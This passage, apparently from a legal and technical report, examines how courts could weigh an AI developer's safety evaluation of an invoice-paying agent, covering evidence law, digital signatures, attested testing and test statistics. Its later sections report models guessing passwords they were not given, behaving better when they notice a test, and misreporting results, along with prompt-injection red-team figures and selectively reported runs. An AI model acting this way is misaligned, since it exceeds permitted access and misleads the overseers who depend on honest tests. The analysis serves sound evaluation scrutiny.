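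Governments have mostly replied that reform would cost too much and slow the courts down. In April 2024 the previous government told the House of Lords that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Baroness Kidron, an independent member, later used the same fact to argue for reform. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she asked how the law can leave computer evidence unexamined if it is so common.

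The worry about cost is reasonable for text messages and routine bank statements, since it would be absurd to call an engineer every time someone wanted to prove the contents of an email. It is a weak objection to the two-stage proposal, because the first stage mostly involves documents that already exist. In a dispute over £400,000, the developer could send the firm its grader's error log at little expense. If the developer has commercial reasons to keep the log private, a court can restrict who may read it.

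### English reform since 2025

The government opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice acknowledged that the presumption amounts, in simple terms, to "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI and algorithms. This would cover Horizon's accounts and automated fraud detection, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, which the ministry regarded as merely captured or recorded by a device. Under that distinction, an AI grader's marks would count as generated evidence, but a plain list of the payments the agent sent might not.

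After the call closed in April 2025, campaigners tried to change the law through a bill on victims and courts. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The law reform charity JUSTICE argued in its briefing to Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), that AI and deepfakes made the amendment more important.

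Chakrabarti returned on 10 March with a milder version, Amendment 21, which would have removed the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would have had to provide a fair opportunity to challenge the evidence. Parallel Parliament reports that Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, left a meeting with the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, believing that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He conceded that this might be right. Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, complained that the government had had long enough to think about it (Parallel Parliament). Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system (transcript published by Westminster Brief).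 Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment the same day.

The change that followed looks small. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) includes an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, with rules to encourage compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". One of these conditions, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, applies when a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied. The party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. In the invoice tests, that party would have to prove that the engineers had given the grader a correct list of verified accounts. But section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated, so even with better compliance, a court would still presume that the grader itself worked properly. The Criminal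 Procedure Rule Committee (2026) signed its next set of amendments on 12 June, most of which took effect on 5 October, and the presumption appears to have survived them.

A criminal rule would not help the firm anyway. Arbuthnot had asked the minister in March to follow up through the Civil Procedure Rules as well, according to Parallel Parliament.

### German speed cameras

Arbuthnot also told the Lords about a letter comparing other countries, in which the minister wrote that systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. This fairly describes how German courts treat speed cameras. In 1993 the Federal Court of Justice developed the idea of a standardised measurement procedure, one whose conditions of use and steps are so firmly fixed that the same circumstances should produce the same result.

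A device normally reaches that status through official approval of its design. The national metrology institute has traditionally examined each type of camera, officials calibrate the individual devices, and a trained operator follows the manual. The court then deducts a tolerance from the reading, typically 3 km/h for speeds up to 100 km/h and 3% above that. The court only has to state the method and the deduction in its judgment, unless there are concrete signs of error, in which case it must examine the measurement further.

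A driver can't easily find concrete signs of error without the data, and this problem reached the Federal Constitutional Court in 2020. A Bavarian authority had fined a motorist and banned him from driving for a month. He asked for material that was not in the court file, including the raw measurement data, but the lower courts saw no need for it because he had not pointed to any error. The Constitutional Court upheld the simplified procedure but ruled that refusing him the material had violated his right to a fair trial. Since judges do not have to search for errors themselves, the accused must be able to do so. The accused must request the material in good time, and it must relate to the alleged offence and be recognisably relevant to the defence.

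That right covers data that exist. Some cameras delete the raw data after calculating a speed, and German courts have disagreed about whether such readings can be used. In 2019 Saarland's state constitutional court held that a court could not use a reading from such a camera, because the driver had no means of checking it. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about unstored data as inadmissible, because the driver had not adequately explained why the constitution would require authorities to create or keep such data.

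The German arrangement has an important advantage over the English one, because an official body examines the device before any court trusts it and the defence can look for mistakes without first having to prove one. But the 2023 decision leaves manufacturers some reason to store less data. An AI developer under the same rule could save itself trouble by deleting its transcripts once the grader had produced a score.

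AI graders are also a long way from standardised measurement. No public body approves types of grader or calibrates individual ones, and there is no accepted tolerance to deduct from a count of bad payments. A grader built on a language model can give different marks to the same transcript on different runs, which the German definition is meant to exclude.

### Proposed Federal Rule 707

The American drafting committee tried to fill the gap in its own rules with proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, if the same evidence from a witness would have had to satisfy Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony. It would have required the evidence to meet Rule 702's standards, which means helping the jury, resting on sufficient facts or data, coming from reliable methods, and reflecting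 a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Many critics disliked the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented advocacy group, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is literally machine-generated. The draft did exempt "simple scientific instruments", for which the committee's reporter had given electric scales and blood pressure machines as examples, but this exemption left out a great deal of ordinary software. Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association thought the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis.

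Others feared that a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to call one. Roth, who testified at one of the hearings, replied that "the status quo already allows this", in a letter quoted by Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her argument is the stronger one, because a technician can already run a facial recognition system and tell the jury the result without knowing how the system works. Roth also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions".

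Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. Some wanted to require one in every case. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable without a witness to explain it.

In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft between those positions. It covers a "product of artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would have to give reasonable notice. Furman also sets out an explanatory note under which judges would ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone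 else could reproduce the output. They would also consider whether independent evaluators and the opponent had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, though an expert could still get it admitted by describing the system's training and showing a low error rate.

The committee did not send the redraft out for comment. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, it wanted to hear from technical experts first, and in June the committee above it agreed to take no action for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee arranged to meet the experts on 15 October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the purpose was to decide whether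 the drafts on AI evidence and deepfakes were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

Rule 707's prospects have since come to look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The rule is therefore mainly useful as a careful statement of what a judge might ask. An American court hearing the invoice case today would have to use the existing rules.

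### Whether Rule 707 would reach an AI-graded report

If the redraft became law, the developer might argue that it doesn't cover the report, because people wrote and signed the report and so it is not a product of AI. This argument should fail for the total of zero if an AI grader supplied that number. The committee has said it is concerned about parties escaping Rule 702 by offering AI output directly or through a witness who knows nothing about its reliability, and putting the output in a signed PDF looks like another way to do that.

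The kind of grading matters more. A simple script might compare the account number on each payment with a list of verified accounts. A clerk could testify to the result without being an expert, so Rule 707 probably would not apply. A language model might instead read each transcript and decide whether the agent had good reason to trust a supplier's email. A human witness would need some knowledge of fraud or security to give that opinion, so the rule probably would apply. One report could easily contain both kinds of result, and the judge would have to separate them.

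The definition of AI also leaves some room for argument. It covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A pass mark in a spreadsheet is a decision of sorts, but lawyers could dispute whether it influences any environment. It probably does if the developer uses the marks to decide on release.

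The tested agent is also an AI system, but this should cause less difficulty. A log showing that the agent sent a payment is evidence of the conduct under test, so the developer who offers it isn't asking the jury to accept the agent's opinion. The log still needs to be accurate, and this reasoning doesn't cover a summary that the agent wrote about its own behaviour.

If the rule applied, the developer's safest course would be to call an engineer who could explain the grader and face cross-examination. To use the exceptional route, the developer might have fraud specialists mark a random sample of transcripts without seeing the grader's marks, and report how often the two disagreed. The sample would need enough genuine failures to show whether the grader catches them, because if the agent rarely misbehaved, even a grader that passed everything would agree with the specialists nearly all the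 time. The firm would also want the transcripts and the grader's instructions so that it could repeat the test, much as Roth recommends.

The redraft could produce an odd result when the firm offers the evidence. Suppose the developer tested the agent again after the loss, and its grader recorded 40 fraudulent payments in 100 attempts. The firm could get past the hearsay rule because the report is its opponent's own statement. But Rule 707 puts the burden on whoever offers the AI output, so the firm might have to prove the reliability of a grader that only the developer has used. The redraft does not address this situation, though a judge could reasonably be impatient with a developer that relied on its grader when releasing the agent and then disputed its reliability in court.

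## What a digital signature, seal or timestamp proves

Cryptography can replace some of the witnesses a court would otherwise need. Suppose the developer finishes its invoice report two months before release and saves it as a PDF. A year later, it wants to show who issued the report, when, and that nobody has changed it since. Software can do what this requires in a few seconds.

### Hashing, signing and timestamping

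The software first calculates a hash of the file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. If someone changes "0 payments to unverified accounts" to "3 payments", or just adds a space, the new hash looks entirely different. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A court with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can therefore check whether a 300-page report has been changed by recalculating the hash and comparing the two.

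Anyone can calculate a report's hash, so the hash does not identify the developer. To identify itself, the developer needs a pair of mathematically related keys, one private and one public. Its software combines the private key with the hash to make a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A company called a trust service provider issues a certificate that connects the public key to the developer's name. If the signature and certificate are valid, someone who controlled the developer's private key signed exactly this file. The signature would be just as valid if an assistant had borrowed the head of safety's signing card and PIN to make it.

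A signature is poor evidence of when a report was signed, because the developer controls the clock on its own computer. After the loss, the developer could write a more flattering report, set the clock back a year and sign with its genuine key. It can rule this out by sending the report's hash to a timestamping authority as soon as the report is finished. The authority adds the time and signs the two together, without seeing the report. The timestamp shows that the file existed by then, but as with a constat, the developer may be showing the court only its best run.

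### Legal effects under eIDAS

A 2014 EU regulation called eIDAS governs these tools. It reserves the strongest legal effects for "qualified" signatures, seals and timestamps, which depend on a provider under public supervision. A signature belongs to a person, such as the head of safety, and a seal to an organisation.

- A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.
- A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and come from the stated source.
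- A qualified timestamp creates a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data attached to them are intact.

A court cannot reject a simpler signature or seal just because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified grade, but the regulation attaches no presumption to it.

National law decides what a handwritten signature proves, so a developer's qualified signature carries whatever weight a French or German court would give a handwritten one. The seal has its own presumption in Article 35. Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals* shows that the version in force since May 2024 keeps this presumption, and the United Kingdom also kept it after leaving the EU. The regulation does not set a standard for rebutting these presumptions.

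Lawmakers trust qualified providers for much the same reasons that Bandel gives for trusting notaries. Under the 2014 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, auditors examine a provider at least every two years, and the supervisory body can withdraw its qualified status. The provider must check each customer's identity in person or by an equally reliable method. It must also have insurance or enough money to pay damages, and keep records for use in court. If a customer reports a stolen key and asks to have a certificate revoked, the provider must publish the revocation within 24 hours. These rules concern keys and identities, and don't require anyone at the provider to read the evaluation report.

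Courts rarely see these tools. *Digitale Beweise im Straf- und Zivilprozess*, by Möllers, Salemi and Schliwinski, reports that parties in German cases often submit emails and web pages as screenshots, which anyone with a phone's photo editor can alter. It counted only 18 qualified validation services in the EU, none of them in Germany.

### Apparent authenticity in Germany

Germany also has a rule, in section 371a of the ZPO, that if a qualified signature on a private electronic document passes the technical check, the court treats the declaration as apparently authentic. An opponent can overcome this only with facts that raise serious doubt about whether the person responsible made the declaration, but does not have to prove a forgery. Meeting this standard is much easier than using the French forgery procedure or disproving a German notary's record.

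The rule could help the firm if the developer disowned an unfavourable report. Suppose the head of safety signed a report of 40 fraudulent payments, and the developer now denies that she did. If she had signed on paper, the firm would have to prove the signature was hers. With a qualified electronic signature, the developer would need facts to support its denial, such as a record that someone used her signing account from Singapore while she was giving a talk in Munich. If the judge found the doubt serious, the firm would have to prove the signature by other evidence.

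Once the court accepts the electronic report as authentic, it has the same force as a signed paper one under section 416.

Section 371a also covers some messages sent through De-Mail, a secure email service. According to a Bundestag paper on the change, users do not need their own qualified signature because the provider signs a confirmation of who sent the message. German lawmakers therefore based apparent authenticity on a supervised system instead of the sender's own key.

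### Public logs

A signature on the finished report comes too late to show whether the testers ran the tests as described, but a public log can start before the report is finished. Such a log may let anyone add entries, but any removal or change should be detectable. Web browsers already use such logs to help catch wrongly issued website certificates.

The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, depends on every entry. The operator signs and publishes the root. Someone who kept an old root can check whether the operator has only added entries since. To show that the developer's report is among a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

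The log becomes more useful if the developer enters a plan before testing, including the hash of the 1,000 tasks, the grader's instructions and the number of runs. If the plan specified one run and the developer later reported the sixth, the firm could ask about the first five. If a developer corrects a report, as OpenAI did with its Astra card, a log could also preserve every version and show which came first.

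The court would have to trust independent observers to compare roots, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people. It would also have to trust the developer to log what really happened. The developer could practise in secret before entering its plan, or enter a false result.

### Tests in attested hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed a way to stop the developer from inventing the result. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted area inside a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The process works roughly as follows:

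1. An outside auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. The computer starts the sealed area, and its security chip signs a record of the software loaded there.
3. The developer and the auditor check that record. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The sealed area runs the test and produces a single result.
5. The chip signs an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and the system publishes the attestation in a public log.

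The developer never sees the auditor's tasks, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the model. The same hardware can later attest that a particular answer came from the tested model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such evidence in court after an accident. In the invoice case, this evidence could show whether the model that paid the £400,000 was the one in the report. A bailiff could not establish that from a version name on a screen.

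The hashes need to cover more than the model, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer unauthorized transactions when it had written instructions on when to ask the user. An attestation that left out those instructions could confirm that a product uses the tested model even if the product is much riskier than the system that was tested.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the sealed area, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip. At these prices, the sealed test cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives the the second figure as 21.7, which is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip. The sealed test was also about 110 times slower than the graphics chip.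 Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

Compression also affected the results. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the sealed area, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on a graphics chip. The system can attest that the developer made the compressed model from the full one, but that doesn't show the two behave alike.

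A court would have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Researchers have published several attacks on hardware of this kind. The auditor could repeat the test on different vendors' machines so that the court need not rely on a single vendor, but then any one compromised machine could leak the model or the test data.

### Cryptographic proofs of a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) replaces the trusted chip with a mathematical proof. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer then converts the model's calculations into a very long list of equations, runs the model on a test input, and can produce a short proof that the model with that hash gives that output for that input, within a small rounding error. Anyone can check the proof without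 seeing the weights. Together, the proofs for all the test questions support the model's overall score.

A customer could later challenge the developer to prove that a disputed output came from the tested model. The developer does not have to prove this for every output at the time, as long as it keeps the information needed to prove it later. The firm would need a record of what the agent read and wrote when it paid the invoice, and any randomness in the agent's output would complicate the check.

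The early system took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to produce one proof for a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, and it required a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds, so almost all the computing falls to the developer. Each token a language model writes needs a separate proof. If the agent wrote only 100 tokens in each of its 1,000 tasks, proving the output of even this toy model would take almost nine years on one machine, although several machines could share the work. South and colleagues acknowledged that the method was not yet practical for the most advanced models. These figures describe a first version from 2024, so they are a poor guide to the method's current performance.

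The court would still have to trust the mathematics, the software that turned the model into equations, and the people who set up the system, because anyone who kept certain secret numbers from the set-up could forge proofs. In the invoice test, proofs about the agent alone would not cover the simulated bank or the grader, which are also programs. Proving that other software ran correctly can be much harder than proving what the model wrote.

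Neither the hardware nor the mathematics can improve a poor test. South and colleagues wrote that their attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The developer could get a valid attestation for a perfect score on invoices that looked nothing like the fraudulent ones, or for a result of zero from a grader that approved every payment.

### How signatures age

A signature's validity can become harder to confirm in the years before a lawsuit. The certificate expires, often after a few years. Someone may steal the private key, or researchers may learn to forge signatures of that type. The EU's 2025 validation rules (EUR-Lex) describe signatures and seals as ensuring integrity and authenticity "provided their validity can be confirmed".

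On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US cybersecurity offices ONCD, NSA, and CISA had also seen no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to remove several older methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance did not describe any of these methods as broken.

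These announcements would not help the firm much in court today. A German judge would want facts that raised serious doubt about this signature, and the firm could not show that the weaknesses affected it. An opponent of Anthropic or OpenAI might point out that these companies hold the unpublished methods and also publish evaluation reports, but nothing suggests that either has forged anything. But if someone published a practical attack on the signing method the developer had used, a forger could produce a convincing signature with any date on it, and an old signature without an independent timestamp would prove very little.

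The developer can prepare for this by renewing its timestamp while the old methods are still sound. It bundles the report with the signature, the certificate, evidence that the certificate was valid at the time, and the old timestamp. An authority then timestamps the whole bundle using a stronger method. If the developer does this in 2027 and someone breaks the old signature method in 2031, the court can still see that the signature existed four years before the attack. The developer has to repeat the process before the new method weakens, and it must keep the original file in case the hash method needs replacing. Renewing after a practical attack is too late, because the new timestamp would protect a forgery just as well. Under eIDAS, a developer can pay a qualified preservation service to handle renewals.

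The developer can also sign new reports with a post-quantum method. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order of June 2026 requires the US government's most important systems to use post-quantum signatures by 2031. But newer methods can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no systems in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, accordingly treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. A cautious developer could sign each report with two schemes based on different mathematics and still renew the timestamps.

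Attested tests age in the same way. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues used conventional cryptography, though they noted that a real system could use post-quantum methods.

### The methods and the five questions

The table assumes that the keys, hardware and mathematics are sound.

| Method | Who issued the report? | Unaltered, and since when? | Tests run as described? | Results measured correctly? | Adequate safety or care? |
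|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash alone | No | Yes, if the court has a trustworthy earlier copy of the hash | No | No | No |
| Qualified signature or seal | Yes: a person for a signature, an organisation for a seal | Unaltered since signing, but the date is uncertain | No | No | No |
| Qualified timestamp | No | Yes, since the stated time | No | No | No |
| Public log | Only if the issuer signs the entry | Yes, since the entry appeared | Partly: can expose departures from a plan logged in advance | No | No |
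| Attested hardware | Only with a separate signature or seal | Yes for the attested result, dated by the log | Yes, for the identified model, code and data | Partly: shows that the stated grader ran, not that it was right | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Only with a separate signature or seal | Yes for the proved outputs, but needs a timestamp for the date | Partly: shows the model's outputs for the stated inputs | Partly: can verify the scoring calculation, not whether the scoring rule was right | No |

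## What test results show about a deployed AI system

The firm could accept that the developer's agent handled 1,000 simulated tasks without paying an unverified account, and still argue that this was weak evidence of safety. The developer's customers together give the agent 2 million real tasks a year, and an agent that passed the test could still make many such payments at that volume.

### The arithmetic of zero failures

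Let p be the chance that the agent makes a bad payment on any one task. If the tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances on another, the agent gets through all 1,000 cleanly with probability (1 − p)^1000. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 1,000 × log(1 − p) = log(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. John D. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) gives this derivation. At a failure rate of 0.3%, 2 million tasks would produce about 6,000 bad payments.

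The figure of 6,000 is an upper limit on the expected number of failures. The true failure rate could be a tenth of 0.3%, or even zero, but a rate well above 0.3% would probably have produced at least one failure in testing. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 2 million tasks, the developer would need about 6 million tests without a failure.

The general form, 3/n for n clean trials, is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?", and recommends it to surgeons who might assume that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed anyone. Readers of AI evaluations could make the same mistake. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that hidden instructions on web pages had failed against Claude Opus 5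 in all 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%.

### Independent and realistic tests

The developer may have written 50 invoice scenarios and made 20 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the agent treats all versions of a scenario alike, the developer has effectively run 50 tests, and the ceiling rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

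Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments containing hidden instructions, with ten attacks in each. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attacks succeeded, all in the same ten environments. If the successes had fallen at random, about 26 environments would have had at least one. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the success rate with those safeguards is 0.27% if a court counts 1,100 independent attacks, or 2.7% if it counts 110 environments. The second figure seems closer to the truth because the earlier successes were clustered by environment.

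The tests also need to resemble the work, because the calculation treats the 1,000 tasks as a random sample of what customers will ask for. Simulated tasks rarely are, so the ceiling can be too high or too low. Suppose one in 500 real invoices is fraudulent, so the agent sees 4,000 frauds a year, and only frauds can cause a bad payment. If all 1,000 simulated invoices were realistic frauds, the ceiling would be 12 bad payments a year. If only 50 were, the report's headline result would still be zero, but the ceiling would be more than 230.

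A test can also leave out the situation in which a model misbehaves. During Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for clear misuse of credentials, such as searching for passwords the model should not have. The classifier never flagged the model in a fixed set of training environments. But when Anthropic gave the model a computer task behind a login screen and supplied no password, the model tried to guess the password in every run. The two results are not directly comparable, because the classifier was designed to catch only clear cases. Even so, someone who read a report containing only the classifier result would have had little reason to expect the password guessing.

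### Models that recognise a test

A realistic test may still mislead if the model can tell it is a test. Needham and colleagues studied this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues updated the method in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 746, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the output was likely to go to a user or to an evaluator. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

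Li and colleagues measured whether a model can identify a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted. A model with this ability may never consider whether it is being tested while paying invoices, and considering it may not change what the model does. To show that recognising a test affects behaviour, a tester has to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

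peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. The only change was an extra line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But it suggests that a newer model may look better partly because it is better at noticing tests.

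Anthropic's own figures also suggest that test awareness affects a model's behavior, though they don't give the size of the effect. According to cheema, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits and linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The choice could have been better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also misbehave in a simulation because it concludes that its actions there have no consequences.

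The invoice developer could check for this fairly easily by running the 1,000 tasks again with a line announcing a test and comparing the results. If the agent never makes a bad payment in either version, though, the developer learns nothing from the comparison, so it would need some tasks hard enough to produce failures.

### Leaked questions and faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was for a time the standard test of AI coding ability. A model proposes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI helped create the set but later stopped recommending it, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One reason was contamination. Models had seen test questions or their solutions in training, so their scores partly reflected memory.

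The grading was also flawed. OpenAI reviewed the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole set. Contamination raises scores and overly strict grading lowers them, so nobody could correct a published score without knowing the size of both effects.

The invoice developer probably wrote its own tasks, so they are less likely to have leaked into the agent's training data from the internet. Its engineers could still have contaminated the test by retraining the agent after each failure and running the same tasks again. In that case, 1,000 passes would show mainly that the agent had learned those tasks. Results on a fresh set of invoices would be much better evidence.

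A lenient grader is the greater danger for a report of zero failures. If the grader catches only half of all bad payments, at random, the upper bound on the true failure rate doubles to 0.6%, or about 12,000 bad payments in 2 million tasks. If the grader consistently misses one kind of fraud, perhaps because the supplier's email deceives both the system and the grader, the clean result sets no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

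AI graders can also favour related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Human review helps, but reviewers can be misled too. peralice at first thought that the graders had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's explanations sounded innocent. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

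### Choosing which runs to report

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI systems. A few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Even if each score is accurate, the best of 27 will usually overstate how good a system is, because luck partly determines which version scores highest. Even limited extra data from the Arena could also raise a model's performance on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms, according to the study's estimate.

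The same effect could make the invoice calculation misleading. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.3%, so a run of 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A developer that makes 27 runs has a 75% chance of getting at least one clean run to publish. The report would describe that run truthfully, but the 95% bound calculated from it in the usual way would mean very little. The firm therefore needs to know how many runs the developer made and why it dropped any of them.

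A developer may also be selective about which incidents its report describes. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the alignment section for Mythos 5.1. The review called the draft accurate but had reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". For example, Anthropic described one incident from outside testing in detail but covered two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' permission to describe those two and considered them less concerning. This explanation may well be right, but readers of the report cannot check it.

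### How hard the testers tried

A clean result can also mean that the testers did not try very hard. Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from a model's responses. It makes 200 attempts to slip hidden instructions into each of 40 coding scenarios. The first version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, so Opus 5 looked safer. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Both the rates and the ranking had changed. (These figures are for models using extended reasoning, without Anthropic's specific filters against such attacks.)

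Anthropic reasonably regards the stronger test as a stress test rather than a prediction. Shade practises on the same scenarios that Gray Swan uses to score it, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt. On a fixed benchmark of attacks from earlier competitions, Fable 5.1's failure rate in coding scenarios was only 0.3% after 15 attempts.

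An invoice fraudster probably falls in between. The fraudster can't rehearse 200 times against the firm's own agent, but may be able to buy the same agent and practise on it, and sending another email costs almost nothing. If the developer's 1,000 tasks contained only familiar scams, the firm could infer little from the zero about how the agent would perform against someone who had studied it. The report would be more useful if it described who designed the frauds and how much time they had.

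### The tested system and the deployed system

The developer's report describes a particular combination of model, tools, instructions and safeguards, and changing the combination can greatly change the results. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at a hidden-instruction attack in a restricted coding environment. When the model instead operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. An agent that reads invoices through an accounting program and one that uses a web browser may need separate tests, even if they use the same model.

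The model answering requests may change partway through a task. In the stronger Shade test, Anthropic's safety filters passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from Opus 4.8's responses, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate of 56.87% therefore poorly describes Fable 5.1 alone, while the zero rate for Fable 5.1's own responses is a poor guide to what a customer with the same filters would get.

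According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, outside testers of Fable 5 had to choose between counting a refusal as a failure and sending the question to Opus 4.8. The two choices could lead to different scores for the same product.

A test can be mislabelled. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier cards had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. Proof that the test ran would not have revealed the error unless someone compared the settings with the label. In the invoice case, the firm would want to compare the tested agent's instructions, permissions and supplier list with its own. If it let the agent add new suppliers, it might have a much riskier system than the one the developer tested.

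### What imperfect tests can still show

The developer can reasonably reply that the report is still useful despite these objections. Even if the 1,000 tasks amount to only 50 independent tests, an agent that failed on 10% of such tasks would pass all 50 only about once in 200 tries. The clean result is therefore good evidence that this agent's failure rate was below 10%. Without any tests, the developer could not rule out even a 50% failure rate.

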